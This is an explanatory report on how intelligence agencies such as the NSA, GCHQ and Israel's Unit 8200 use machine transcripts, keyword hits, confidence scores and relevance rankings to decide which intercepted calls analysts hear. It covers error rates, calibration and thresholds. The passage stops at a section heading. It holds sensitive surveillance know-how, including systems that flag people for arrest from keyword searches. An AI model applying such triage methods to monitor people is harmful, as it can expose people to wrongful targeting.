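# How far analysts rely on machine transcripts and confidence scores when sorting intercepted calls

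## Why intercepted calls are ranked before anyone listens

Signals intelligence is a state's collection and analysis of other people's communications, such as phone calls, radio traffic and messages. Recorded speech is slow to analyse because someone who knows the language has to listen to a call before anyone can confidently report what the speakers meant. Agencies record far more speech than their linguists can hear, so they triage it, deciding which intercepted calls a person hears first, later or never. Each item they sort is called a cut, a recorded piece of intercepted speech that is usually a call or part of one.

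Software now does much of the sorting. It transcribes speech, searches for words, assigns confidence scores to what it finds and ranks the calls, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps. This report examines how far analysts rely on the transcripts and scores when they choose what to hear and what to believe, and which relevant calls they miss as a result.

### Listening as the bottleneck

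An hour of conversation takes about an hour to listen to. A linguist can skim a page of text for a name in seconds but can't skim a phone call the same way, and has to replay parts several times when the line is bad or the dialect is unfamiliar. Speakers who suspect a wiretap may also talk in code. Linguists at the FBI, which intercepts calls in US national-security cases, had to catch coded words and cryptic hints while sorting through thousands of hours of audio, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005).

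The auditors' figures for the shortage are old, but they come from outside the bureau and are in hours. The number of FBI linguists rose from 883 to 1,214 by April 2004, while the bureau's collection in the main counterterrorism languages rose by 45 per cent between the 2001 and 2003 fiscal years. In the first quarter of fiscal 2004, it had enough linguists to review 76 per cent of what it intercepted in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases. The auditors calculated that more than 119,000 hours in languages associated with counterterrorism, and more than 370,000 in languages associated with counterintelligence, had gone unheard since September 2001. Those totals are rough, partly because the FBI's systems could not filter out unintelligible audio or modem tones, which don't need translating. Hiring was also slow. Vetting eliminated over 90 per cent of applicants for contract work,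 and processing the rest took about 13 months.

According to the website Privacy SOS's summary of a later audit, 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours of audio had gone unheard. Counterintelligence accounted for 1.1 million of those hours and counterterrorism for 47,000. The FBI called the counterterrorism figure a miscalculation and said the true number was about a tenth of that. It also said, in a statement quoted by the journalist Lengel, that it had reviewed everything from its highest-priority cases in 2008. If so, the backlog was a result of triage, because officials had ranked whole cases and linguists had listened to the highest-ranked ones.

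Bulk recording has widened the gap between the number of calls agencies collect and the number analysts can hear. WKNO FM (2014), quoting The Washington Post, described a US National Security Agency (NSA) system that recorded every call in one country and held billions of them for 30 days, while analysts listened to a fraction of 1 per cent. SAN's *‘A million calls an hour’* relayed a press investigation reporting that Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, stored data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio on Microsoft servers. A linguist who listened for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to get through that much audio. The supply of linguists is not growing to match. Monterey County Now's *Force Reduction* reported that the US military's language school had fewer instructors for its 2025–26 budget year and faced a $30 million cut.

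### The path of one call

Agencies rarely publish what happens to a call after they intercept it. Leaked articles from the NSA's internal newsletter, official tests of speech software and design projects that involved the intelligence community each show part of the process, and the parts fit together reasonably well. Suppose two men talk for four minutes by mobile phone in a language that six of an agency's linguists understand.

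An analyst may already have selected a call by listing one of the two phone numbers as a target, but if the system records everything on the network, no person has yet made any choice about it. Software then looks for the stretches of the recording that contain speech. Engineers treat this as a separate task. *Speech Analytics* (2013), from the US standards institute NIST, lists speech detection, transcription and keyword search among the tasks NIST has evaluated. No person needs to take part, and if the software mistakes a faint voice for noise, it may discard that voice before any later stage.

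Software then labels the calls by language and sometimes by the speaker's identity and gender. The language label determines which linguists are likely to receive the call. To identify the speaker, the software compares the voice with statistical models of known targets, so it can recognize a target who has changed phones. According to NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), veteran linguists were slow to believe this. An analyst can check a proposed match, but checking every label would require listening to every call, which the labels are meant to avoid.

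Speech recognition software then writes a machine transcript, which is text that nobody has corrected. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose one of the men says *he will not bring the money to Belgrade on Friday* and the transcript reads *he will bring the money to bell grade on Friday*. The software has deleted "not", substituted "bell" for "Belgrade" and inserted "grade". The speaker said ten words, so these three errors give a word error rate of 30 per cent.

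The 30 per cent error rate leaves out most of what matters to an analyst. The transcript reverses the meaning of the sentence and loses the one place name that someone might search for, but three harmless slips on small words could have produced the same rate. The rate can also exceed 100 per cent, because software can add more words than the speaker said. In *Babel*, a briefing on a speech research programme at the US intelligence community's research agency, Harper gave the example of "recognize speech" transcribed as "wreck a nice beach", which makes four errors in a six-word sentence, or 67 per cent. Bad audio raises the rate. Outside intelligence work, ALCF's *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* similarly reported that publicly available recognisers struggle with police radio.

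People return to the process to supply search words. A keyword hit is a place in the audio where software reports one of those words. Each hit has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be correct. Each word in a transcript can have one too. The software does not show analysts hits or calls that score below a set threshold. Harper gave an example of ten seconds of speech in which the searched word occurs three times and the software proposes four hits, scored 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. An analyst who sees only the top two gets one correct hit and one false alarm, and misses the other two occurrences. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 recovers one of them. Someone has to choose the threshold, but may do so long before the call takes place and without any particular call in mind.

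A relevance score, unlike a confidence score, estimates the expected intelligence value of a whole call, and software uses it to order the queue. The score can draw on keyword hits, speaker labels or the phone numbers involved. NSA's *Technology to Help Transcribers* (2003) outlined a scheme in which expert analysts would supply the criteria and a scoring engine would apply them to voice files to set the order of transcription. A file could therefore come last without anyone having examined it. A call can easily score high on confidence and low on relevance, or the reverse. If two people order lunch on a clear line, the software will be nearly certain of their words, which have no intelligence value. A threat muttered in a moving car may be valuable but hard to transcribe with confidence.

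A person listens to the call only at this stage, if at all. NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* (2024) describes three typical jobs that the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which the NSA founded at North Carolina State University, worked on with design students. A scanner looks for information that answers an intelligence requirement and merits a report. A translator puts the foreign speech into coherent English. A quality controller reviews the summaries, the translations and the reports that cite them. The scanner matters most for our two men, because the translator and quality controller are unlikely ever to see the call unless the scanner takes an interest in it.

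Analysts may read a call's transcript before listening to the recording, or instead of listening. Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024) worked with intelligence analysts on *Confides*, a display that underlines each word of a transcript, with the strength of the line showing the confidence score. It also gives an average score for each segment to show which parts of a recording the software had difficulty transcribing. Designers can also let people decide the order in which calls are handled. In *LAS Partnership*, a student prototype for quality controllers, Crkvenjas and Noel (2023) let the team set priorities rather than the software, because they thought it was important for analysts to control this.

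Because storage is limited, a low-ranked call may be deleted before anyone listens to it, even if no one decided to skip it. The NSA system with the 30-day store deleted its oldest calls as new ones arrived. FBI systems also deleted audio to make room, and in three of the eight offices that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General tested, recordings related to Al Qaeda may have been deleted before a linguist reviewed them.

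### Counting what gets through

Two easily confused measures describe how well the whole process works. In an invented example, 1,000 cuts arrive in a day, 40 of them are relevant, and the software passes 100 to analysts.

| | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Brought to an analyst** | 30 | 70 |
| **Not brought to an analyst** | 10 | 890 |

Recall is the share of all relevant calls that the process brings to an analyst, here 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Precision is the share of the calls brought to an analyst that are relevant, here 30 out of 100, or 30 per cent. The ten relevant calls in the bottom row are missed calls, which no analyst hears because the process ranked them too low or did not flag them.

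Analysts notice poor precision all day because they spend minutes on every irrelevant call. They don't notice poor recall in the same way, because they never hear the relevant calls that were missed. If they had time for only 50 of these cuts, and 25 of those were relevant, precision would rise to 50 per cent and recall would fall to 62.5 per cent. The queue would seem better to the analysts, even though they would miss more relevant calls. In the NSA article on finding nuggets, the author admits not knowing how many wrongdoers the agency had overlooked in traffic that it could not scan.

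### Three kinds of reliance

An analyst who works down a queue from the top relies on the ranking to choose which calls to hear. One who reads a transcript and closes the file without playing the audio relies on the transcript to decide whether to listen. One who accepts a surprising name because the software scored it 0.9, or disregards it because the score was 0.3, relies on the confidence score to decide what to believe. An analyst can rely on one of these without relying on the others. For example, a linguist may distrust every transcript and listen to each call in full, but still depend entirely on the ranking because they hear only the calls the software put first.

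With millions of hours of stored recordings, some reliance on machine output is unavoidable, and it is not a fault in itself. Automation bias means giving that output more weight than its accuracy warrants, so nobody can diagnose it without knowing how accurate the output is. The software's confidence scores are an uncertain guide. When the Library of Congress (2020) tried speech-to-text on archive recordings, many with regional and older styles of speech, the scores were sometimes highly inaccurate. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 per cent of words with that score are right. Engineers call scores calibrated when they match accuracy in this way.

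Over-reliance produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine didn't flag something, as when a scanner never opens the Belgrade call because a search for "Belgrade" found nothing. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, such as a report that the money is coming on Friday. Agencies and vendors often respond to these concerns by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take or approve a given step. They need to specify which step, because a quality controller may carefully check one report while another call goes unheard without anyone having decided to skip it.

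Most evidence about how agencies manage these steps is secret. The Intercept (2015) found nothing in the documents leaked by Edward Snowden to show whether the NSA transcribes or searches some of its huge stores of voice data, and the agency would not say. Even the students who designed for the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences had no existing analyst software to refer to, and used the Nixon White House tapes in place of real intercepts. Some of what has leaked is close to advertising. NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011) describes a new user in Texas who found an unreported recording of a drug-trafficking target the morning after his training, but it doesn't count the searches that found nothing or the calls that searches missed. The FBI audits are more independent, but they measure the backlog, not how well any software sorts calls. Most measurements of how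 people use transcripts and scores come from laboratories and from similar work outside intelligence, and they apply to analysts only by analogy.

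## What agencies have disclosed about machine ranking of calls

Most public evidence on machine ranking concerns the NSA between 2003 and 2011 and Israel's Unit 8200 since October 2023. A British assessment from 2009 gives the only error rates in this material that come from real intercepted calls.

The NSA evidence consists of articles from *SIDtoday*, an internal newsletter in which staff of the agency's signals intelligence directorate described their work to colleagues. Most of the writers ran the programmes they described or were trying to attract users for them. The articles are good evidence of what existed and what its builders hoped for, but none includes an error rate.

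### NSA plans and tools, 2003 to 2006

FORESTPROWL, the earliest of these projects, began because the NSA's Office of International Crime and Narcotics was losing Spanish transcribers in 2003 while receiving more calls than they could process. A Spanish linguist wrote in the agency's newsletter (NSA, 2003) that on a typical day a linguist could scan hundreds of items, most of them unproductive.

The office hired a contractor to test whether Nexidia's commercial software could find specified words in intercepted recordings. Under the plan, the software would convert each recording into a phonetic index, a record of its speech sounds. A separate scoring engine would then search the index using the expert analysts' criteria. A call could therefore rank last because nobody had listed a word in it, even if the software had indexed that word perfectly.

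The NSA article describes the criteria as a way to capture what senior analysts knew. Beginners would get more done because they would start with the most promising calls. They would also have learned the job from a queue that their seniors' criteria had already filtered. The office had completed only a proof of concept by then. It was encouraged by the results, which the article omits, and was using military counterdrug money to build the full tool. The article shows that part of the NSA wanted a machine-scored queue in 2003, but not that any analyst worked from one.

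RHINEHART, a related tool also built on Nexidia's software, started as a prototype in 2004. By 2006 it operated across many missions and languages, according to NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006). In a live search, the software checked incoming calls against standing lists of words and alerted analysts to hits. In a retrospective search, an analyst could search months of stored calls for new words, perhaps a name that became significant only after the calls came in. Suggested search terms included "detonator" and the less obvious "hydrogen peroxide". A retrospective search can find a call that the live search did not flag, provided the agency still has the recording.

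In the article's one success story about RHINEHART, analysts searched Persian-language traffic for "negotiations" or "America" and found an important call about the formation of the new Iraqi government. Both words are common enough that the search probably returned many other calls, but the article gives no count.

The more ambitious VoiceRT was designed to index and tag 1 million cuts a day. The NSA planned to start it in Baghdad in September 2006, as part of a programme to shorten the time between intercepting a call and acting on it. The target comes from an article written before the launch and doesn't show how many cuts the system went on to process. More than 200 analysts had access to some of the agency's speech and media search tools at the time. If 200 analysts had worked only on Baghdad's calls and each scanned 500 cuts a day, they would have got through 100,000, a tenth of the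 target, leaving the other 900,000 checked only by the software's indexing.

Word search still requires someone to think of the words to search for. The NSA hoped to reduce that dependence with Intelligence Value Estimation, which would use analysts' past choices to predict which calls they would want. Picone (2006), in *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, compared it to how Amazon predicts what shoppers will buy. The estimate would draw on a call's content and technical data about its signal. Picone asked readers to imagine arriving at work to find the five intercepts most in need of transcription at the top of the queue.

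This would have been a full relevance score, with software inferring some of the criteria that senior analysts wrote for FORESTPROWL. It would probably have favoured calls like the ones analysts already opened, so it would have helped little with a target unlike anyone they had followed. Picone did not raise this problem. He described the feature as under development and wrote about most of its benefits in the future tense. He said a single analyst would be able to sort through millions of cuts a day and concentrate on the few that mattered, and that the NSA could increase its collection by orders of magnitude without putting more strain on its analysts. If it did so with the same number of analysts, they would hear a smaller share of the calls, however good the ranking was.

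Later that August, NSA's *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept* (2006) described a plan to filter calls even earlier. The agency could find far more data than it could send back to analysts, so its language technology office wanted to put software close to the points of interception. Researchers were looking for a way to scan all voice traffic for key words before the system selected any of it by phone number. Voice scanning was still a goal; the prototype that the office was about to demonstrate identified languages in text. If voice scanning had worked, keyword hits could have determined which calls the agency stored, and therefore which calls analysts could search later.

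### A British test on intercepted calls

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its domestic Security Service, MI5, measured how well speech-to-text software handled their own intercepts. They worked on the technology through a joint group, the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* is a technical paper that the group wrote in December 2009 at the Security Service's request, and it leaked in 2015. The group recommended small pilot deployments and more money for research and development, so it had a reason to present the software as promising but unfinished. But its figures came from a documented comparison in which both agencies took part.

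The test material was 56 hours of intercepted speech, most of it in Northern Irish accents. The agencies had it transcribed by hand, then used it to train and test three commercial speech recognisers.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, first test | Words correct, first test | Word error rate, later | Words correct, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BBN** | 63% | 42% | 60% | 45% |
| **IBM** | 82% | 32% | 76% | 42% |
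| **SAIL** | 101% | 20% | 101% | 20% |

Inserted words count as errors, so the two measures do not add up to 100 per cent and SAIL's error rate could exceed 100 per cent. The later figures for BBN and IBM were measured after further tuning, which SAIL did not receive.

BBN's software got more words right than IBM's in 58 of the 59 files, though the reasons for the gap are uncertain. The IBM engineer who helped the Security Service was new to the field, while GCHQ had licensed BBN's software since 2002. The recordings also merged both sides of each conversation, which makes speech harder to process. The group thought it was too early to choose between them on accuracy after one experiment, but preferred BBN for its long experience with intercepts.

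A sample in the appendix shows what such error rates mean for a reader. In it, a speaker mentions Derry and expects a call, maybe some time on Thursday morning. BBN's software, as delivered in 2007, ended its transcript with "communal experts will but the coma mission and mourn". The 2009 version, trained on intercepted speech, recovered "call", "maybe" and "morning" but missed both "Derry" and "Thursday".

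GCHQ had used the BBN software operationally since about 2004, but the group judged that the software's unaided transcripts had been too inaccurate to have any value. So GCHQ's analysts could hardly have read them instead of listening to the calls, however much they trusted machines.

The same software could still find calls worth hearing. GCHQ adjusted the software's language model, the part that estimates which words are likely to occur together, to favour particular words or strings. GCHQ first used this to find numbers spoken by Caribbean drug traffickers. It detected telephone numbers with high reliability, even though the recogniser's word error rate was above 100 per cent.

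These two results are compatible. A telephone number is a long run of words from a very small vocabulary, and the software only had to detect such a run. It could flag the right call even if it garbled the rest of the conversation and some of the digits. In one later case it recognised the digits well enough for GCHQ to report them to analysts. A transcript can therefore have too many word errors to read and still be usable for triage, although the group gave no recall or precision figure to support "high reliability".

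GCHQ had made much less progress with other words. It had one such search in use and had difficulty getting analysts to suggest suitable terms. The group did not explain why, but analysts may have doubted the software or struggled to name a word that separates a valuable call from ordinary talk. The words the recogniser handled best included "yeah", "hello" and "morning", but also "Belfast" and "passport". In the short term, the group expected more benefit from software that separates or identifies the speakers on a recording than from word searches.

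Accuracy depended heavily on training material, and careful transcription cost about £1,500 for each hour of speech. The group thought systems could reach word error rates of 30 to 40 per cent with hundreds of hours of this material, and 300 to 400 hours would cost about half a million pounds. The material also had to resemble the calls. On one set of the NSA's recordings in US English, software trained on public speech had an error rate about 20 percentage points higher than on public speech itself, so a recogniser's published accuracy could overstate how well it would work on an agency's own calls. Training the software on recordings from the same source reduced the gap by about 13 points.

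The assessment also provides some of the information missing from the NSA newsletters. The NSA had used BBN's software for at least ten years, and the British results were comparable to its experience on intercepts, though somewhat worse. Based on the NSA's results in other languages, the group would have expected an error rate of about 50 per cent with this amount of training material. RHINEHART searched phonetic indexes, so these rates do not apply to it directly. But they suggest that NSA analysts reading machine transcripts of foreign-language calls in those years would often have found about as many errors as correct words.

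### HLT Labs in 2011

In 2011 the NSA deployed HLT (human language technology) Labs, a set of speech tools, to Afghanistan, to its offices in Texas and Georgia, and to sites in Latin America. In a September 2011 article, the NSA official in charge of modernising language analysis described Spanish as the most mature of the deployed languages, with the most accurate keyword search. The head of one Latin American site reported finding intelligence on a Cuban official in a fraction of the usual time.

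In the NSA newsletter that May, an analyst from the Texas office credited the tools with finding tunnels in Tijuana and identifying bomb threats in Mexico City, and called the discovery of the technology life-changing.

Both authors also admitted limits, and these admissions are more credible because both had an interest in promoting the tools. Engineers had little Pashto or Farsi speech to train on, and the Texas analyst expected the Afghan tools to need many months to match the Spanish ones. Noise on VHF radio intercepts seriously degraded the results, although analysts could still find target speakers on frequencies they had not known about. On these noisy channels, voice identification seems to have been more useful than word search, which fits what the British group had predicted. Linguists working on Spanish calls could get real help from a keyword search, while their colleagues on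 the Afghan mission, which was also short of linguists, got less.

The NSA planned to include HLT Labs in SPIRITFIRE, an agency-wide voice system, in 2012. Security Affairs described SPIRITFIRE as a replacement for VoiceRT that could process more data faster. All these systems are now dated, so their error rates are weak evidence about current software, and a 2011 newsletter cannot show what NSA linguists use today.

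### Unit 8200 since October 2023

More recent evidence comes from journalists' investigations of the Israeli military. They draw on official statements, company documents and interviews with anonymous sources, which support different conclusions.

Official statements confirm that machines are part of the process but give little detail. The Israeli military said that AI tools made its intelligence work more accurate and that a person who knows Arabic should check translations (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Associated Press). This rule suggests that software produces the first translation, but it does not show how often anyone carries out the check.

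One officer has spoken publicly about the technology under his own name. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff presented himself in a 2024 lecture as the head of an army project to build a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT. The army wanted to train it on all the Arabic data that Israel had ever held. He said existing models could process the standard Arabic of news and literature but not spoken dialects, the kind of Arabic people use on the phone.

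Company documents show more about the scale of the work than about how it is done. The Microsoft data that Mednick and colleagues reviewed show heavy use of transcription and translation tools after October 2023. The estimate of 200 million hours of audio also comes from leaked Microsoft documents. It was converted from 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, and according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, nobody can tell how much of that data belongs to Unit 8200. Dozens of army units buy Microsoft's cloud services, so the estimate should not be taken as a measure of recorded calls.

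The companies and the military dispute parts of this account. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls through its services. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it to store or process data. Amnesty International says Microsoft has since reportedly ended some of Unit 8200's use of its cloud storage.

The only accounts of how officers use the transcripts come from anonymous sources. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. He searches the text for terms and patterns, such as people giving each other directions. A person's profile shows who called whom and when, but an officer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or even see a translated transcript. The NSA's tools put recordings in order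 for a linguist to hear, whereas an officer using this system can start from call records or translated text and finish without playing any audio. Another officer described cases in which the military had chosen targets wrongly because software had mistranslated Arabic into Hebrew.

Newer software may also make errors that are harder to notice. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can add text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. Anyone who read BBN's "coma mission" in 2007 would have known that something had gone wrong, but a reader can't tell from a fluent sentence that the threat in it was invented. The Microsoft data do not show which OpenAI models the military used, so nobody can tie this fault in Whisper to a particular case.

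The people who spoke to +972 Magazine described something closer to ranking. Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to classify information, transcribe and translate spoken Arabic, and search for keywords. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking". The unit also developed a system called "noisy message", which rates text messages by how dangerous they seem. This is the kind of relevance score Picone had imagined, but the sources did not describe an equivalent for phone calls.

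Such tools now let commanders in the West Bank who know no Arabic read raw intelligence in Hebrew, without going through Unit 8200's language centres, and then select people for arrest. These commanders could not catch a mistranslation by playing the recording. Several sources credited the stored calls with preventing attacks and saving Israeli lives. Others thought the number of arrests the tools made possible was a bigger problem than accuracy, since a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone.

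Unit 8200 was still training its large model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The model is meant to answer questions about specific people. An officer would receive an answer drawn from many intercepts and would have to search for the calls behind it. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that relying blindly on such models could lead to mistakes because their answers often make no sense.

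Keyword search also had trouble with code words. In a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, a person familiar with the work said that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb. The software could not distinguish these coded conversations from talk about fruit. Two former senior military leaders said that an internal audit had found Arabic-language tools that failed to interpret key slang. Another audit reportedly found a language tool less accurate than a human officer. The Post's report gives no error rates from either audit.

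The unit was also losing people who could have caught such errors. Three sources told the Post that it had cut Arabic specialists as it reorganised around engineering. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, had argued in a book that within five years technology could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages. Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish between findings from software and from people. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew which findings came from software. The military's rules require an officer to sign off on any recommendation from these systems.

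Much of the reporting on Israeli military AI concerns Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. An officer may examine someone's calls because of a high score, but Lavender does not rank the calls themselves.

### The share of calls that nobody hears

The NSA and British documents end in 2011, so they cannot show how either country ranks calls now. +972 Magazine reported that British intelligence agencies were developing their own large language models and that the CIA had built a tool similar to ChatGPT for open-source information, which does not include intercepted calls. Former British and American security officials told the magazine that Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries in building AI into intelligence analysis. They were speaking about analysis in general and gave no figures on calls.

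The NSA articles, the British assessment and the reports on Unit 8200 don't include the most useful number, the share of calls that software ranks too low for anyone to hear. VoiceRT's million cuts a day was an intake target, and Microsoft's terabytes measure storage. An agency could work out this share by counting the calls its software processed and the calls a person played.

*From Speech Recognition to Algorithmic Triage*, a 2026 conference paper, treats this filtering before human judgement as itself a form of power. It argues that such systems shift accountability away from human institutions whose decisions people can contest, and it proposes an unfinished method for auditing voice software. Outsiders would need those two counts from an agency to begin such an audit of its queue.

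## How words and scores give a call its place in the queue

None of the disclosures from the NSA, GCHQ or Unit 8200 shows how they calculate a recording's place in a queue. Published research on speech search shows how the calculation can work. Some of it uses test recordings from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, but the measurements come from laboratories, not working queues.

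### Competing words and their probabilities

A recogniser generates many possible versions of a sentence and gives each a probability, based on how well it fits the sound and how likely its words are to occur together. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, give the example of a speaker who says "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable version, at 0.16, is "I do inside", which gets every word wrong. Seven less probable versions contain "doing", with a combined probability of 0.49, and three contain "fine", with a combined probability of 0.28. Choosing the most probable word at each position gives "by doing fine", which has only one error.

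A search for "fine" in the transcript "I do inside" will find nothing, but a search that includes the rejected versions will return a hit with a score of 0.28. The threshold determines whether an analyst sees it.

Recognisers of this kind store their alternatives in a lattice, a network in which every path is a possible sentence. A word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths through it. Mangu and colleagues simplified these lattices into short lists of candidate words for each position, and tested the lists on telephone conversations where the recogniser got more than a third of the words wrong. At a quarter of the positions only one candidate remained, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. Another quarter had two candidates, and the more probable one was right 90 per cent of the time. Where the top two candidates had close scores, choosing the higher one was little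 better than picking at random.

Many newer recognisers use a single neural network that writes text in fragments called tokens. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing the result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software then combines the probabilities of a word's tokens into one score for the word. Suppose it writes "Belgrade" as "bel", with a probability of 0.9, and "grade", with 0.5. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, average the token probabilities, which would give the word 0.7. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, got their best results from raw probabilities by taking the lowest, here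 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, an analyst would see the hit only under the first method.

Buyers may not know which method their system uses. Amazon does not disclose how it calculates the scores that Ha and colleagues built into their display for intelligence analysts.

### Calibration

To test whether scores are calibrated, so that words scored 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time, researchers sort words or tokens into bins by score and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

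ECE = sum over all bins of (words in the bin ÷ all words) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. In an invented example, a recogniser outputs 100 words that fall into three bins.

| Average confidence | Words | Correct words | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
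| 0.35 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 per cent. The largest gap, here 15 per cent, is the maximum calibration error. It matters to anyone who relies on scores in that range, because a reader of the middle bin would expect 22 or 23 correct words and get 18.

Jia and Van hamme measured both errors for raw word scores, then for scores from a small correction model they trained on speech with known transcripts. All the figures are percentages.

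| Test speech | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected | Largest gap, raw | Largest gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 1.67 | 0.35 | 17.91 | 8.17 |
| Dinner-party conversation | 10.79 | 3.42 | 23.59 | 7.46 |
| Volunteers' recordings, correction trained on audiobooks | 23.84 | 18.62 | 47.21 | 32.78 |
| Volunteers' recordings, correction trained on similar recordings | 23.84 | 2.27 | 47.21 | 12.15 |

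The recogniser had been trained only on audiobooks, and its word error rate on the volunteers' recordings was 45.8 per cent. Intercepted calls are probably more like those recordings or the dinner party than like an audiobook. The correction worked well on the volunteers' speech only after the researchers trained it on 20,000 similar utterances. An agency would likewise need to train it on hand-transcribed calls, which are costly to produce.

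Noise also makes confident errors more common. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper on 400 English sentences with added noise. When the noise was much louder than the speech, the expected calibration error (ECE) for tokens was 8.6 per cent, and 11.1 per cent of tokens were wrong but scored above 0.7. Lowering only the scores that looked suspect reduced the ECE to 3.6 per cent and the confident errors to 6.6 per cent. Even when the speech was clearly louder than the noise, 5 per cent of tokens were confident errors.

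These measurements leave out two kinds of error that could badly mislead an analyst. Jia and Van hamme excluded words the recogniser dropped, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score. Huo and colleagues removed obviously invented text before they began. An analyst can therefore infer little from a low calibration error about the risk of a missing "not" or a sentence that nobody spoke.

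Calibration is also different from the ability to separate right words from wrong ones. A recogniser that scored every word 0.8 and got 80 per cent of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to find the mistakes. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested raw scores from Whisper's large version on dinner-party speech, a randomly chosen correct word outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. After they retrained a copy of the model to judge transcripts, the figure rose to about 90 per cent. On audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme's correction improved the calibration of the word scores but made them slightly worse at separating right from wrong.

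### Confidence, importance and truth

A confidence score estimates how likely it is that someone said a particular word. Even if every word in "the money is coming on Friday" scores highly, the speaker may be lying, mistaken or repeating a rumour. Better calibration would not reveal this, because researchers check the scores against what speakers said, not whether it was true.

In the case study by Ha and colleagues, which used the Nixon White House tapes, an analyst wants to know when two pandas from China were due to arrive in the United States. The transcript contains "April 1st" twice, each time with a score of 100 per cent. Those scores are strong evidence that somebody in the room said "April 1st", but the speaker could have had the date wrong, or the plan could have changed later. An average score can also hide doubt about the word an analyst cares about. One line averages 80 per cent,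 but "pandas", the word the analyst had searched for, scores 52 per cent.

A transcript can also get a sentence's meaning wrong when every word in it has a high score. In the Belgrade call, the man said "he", "will", "bring", "the" and "money", so each of those words could deserve a high score even though the transcript left out his "not".

Confidence scores also don't measure a call's importance, which depends on who is speaking and what analysts already know. A recogniser usually lacks that information, so the relevance score has to account for it. However, many methods calculate relevance partly from confidence scores.

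### Keyword hits and thresholds

Keyword search software, such as the system in *End-to-End Open Vocabulary Keyword Search* (2021), gives each hit a confidence score. To set a threshold, researchers commonly try different values on recordings with known answers, keep the best one and apply it unchanged to new recordings. *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection* (2024) follows this procedure on IARPA's Babel recordings in five languages, including Pashto and Zulu. If new calls are noisier than the recordings used for tuning, the threshold may exclude more genuine hits than intended.

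A single threshold also treats words unequally, because scores for one word may cluster near 0.9 and scores for another near 0.4. *End-to-End Open Vocabulary Keyword Search With Multilingual Neural Representations* (2023) therefore adjusts the scores word by word before applying a shared threshold. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) compares shared and separate thresholds for 36 keywords using F1, which combines precision and recall. The best separate threshold for each keyword gave an average F1 of 69 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for one shared threshold. But the researchers needed test recordings in which they knew where each word occurred to find those separate thresholds. An analyst who adds a new name to the search list has no such recordings, so the name gets a threshold tuned for other words.

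A confidence score means little outside the system that produced it. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested thresholds for flagging doubtful results from Google's recogniser. Using 480 dictated phrases, they chose a threshold of 0.93. Scores below it flagged 85 per cent of the phrases that contained an error and 25 per cent of those that didn't. A user who assumed that any score above 0.8 was safe would have missed some of those warnings.

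Choosing a threshold also means deciding how bad a missed call is compared with a false alarm. IARPA's MATERIAL programme, which tested English-language searches of foreign speech and text, included this trade-off in its scoring. *Segmenting Subtitles for Correcting ASR Segmentation Errors* (2021) gives the formula as 1 − (miss rate + β × false-alarm rate), averaged over all searches. A higher β gives false alarms more weight. The people running the search have to choose β because it can't be calculated from the audio.

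### Combining hits into a relevance score

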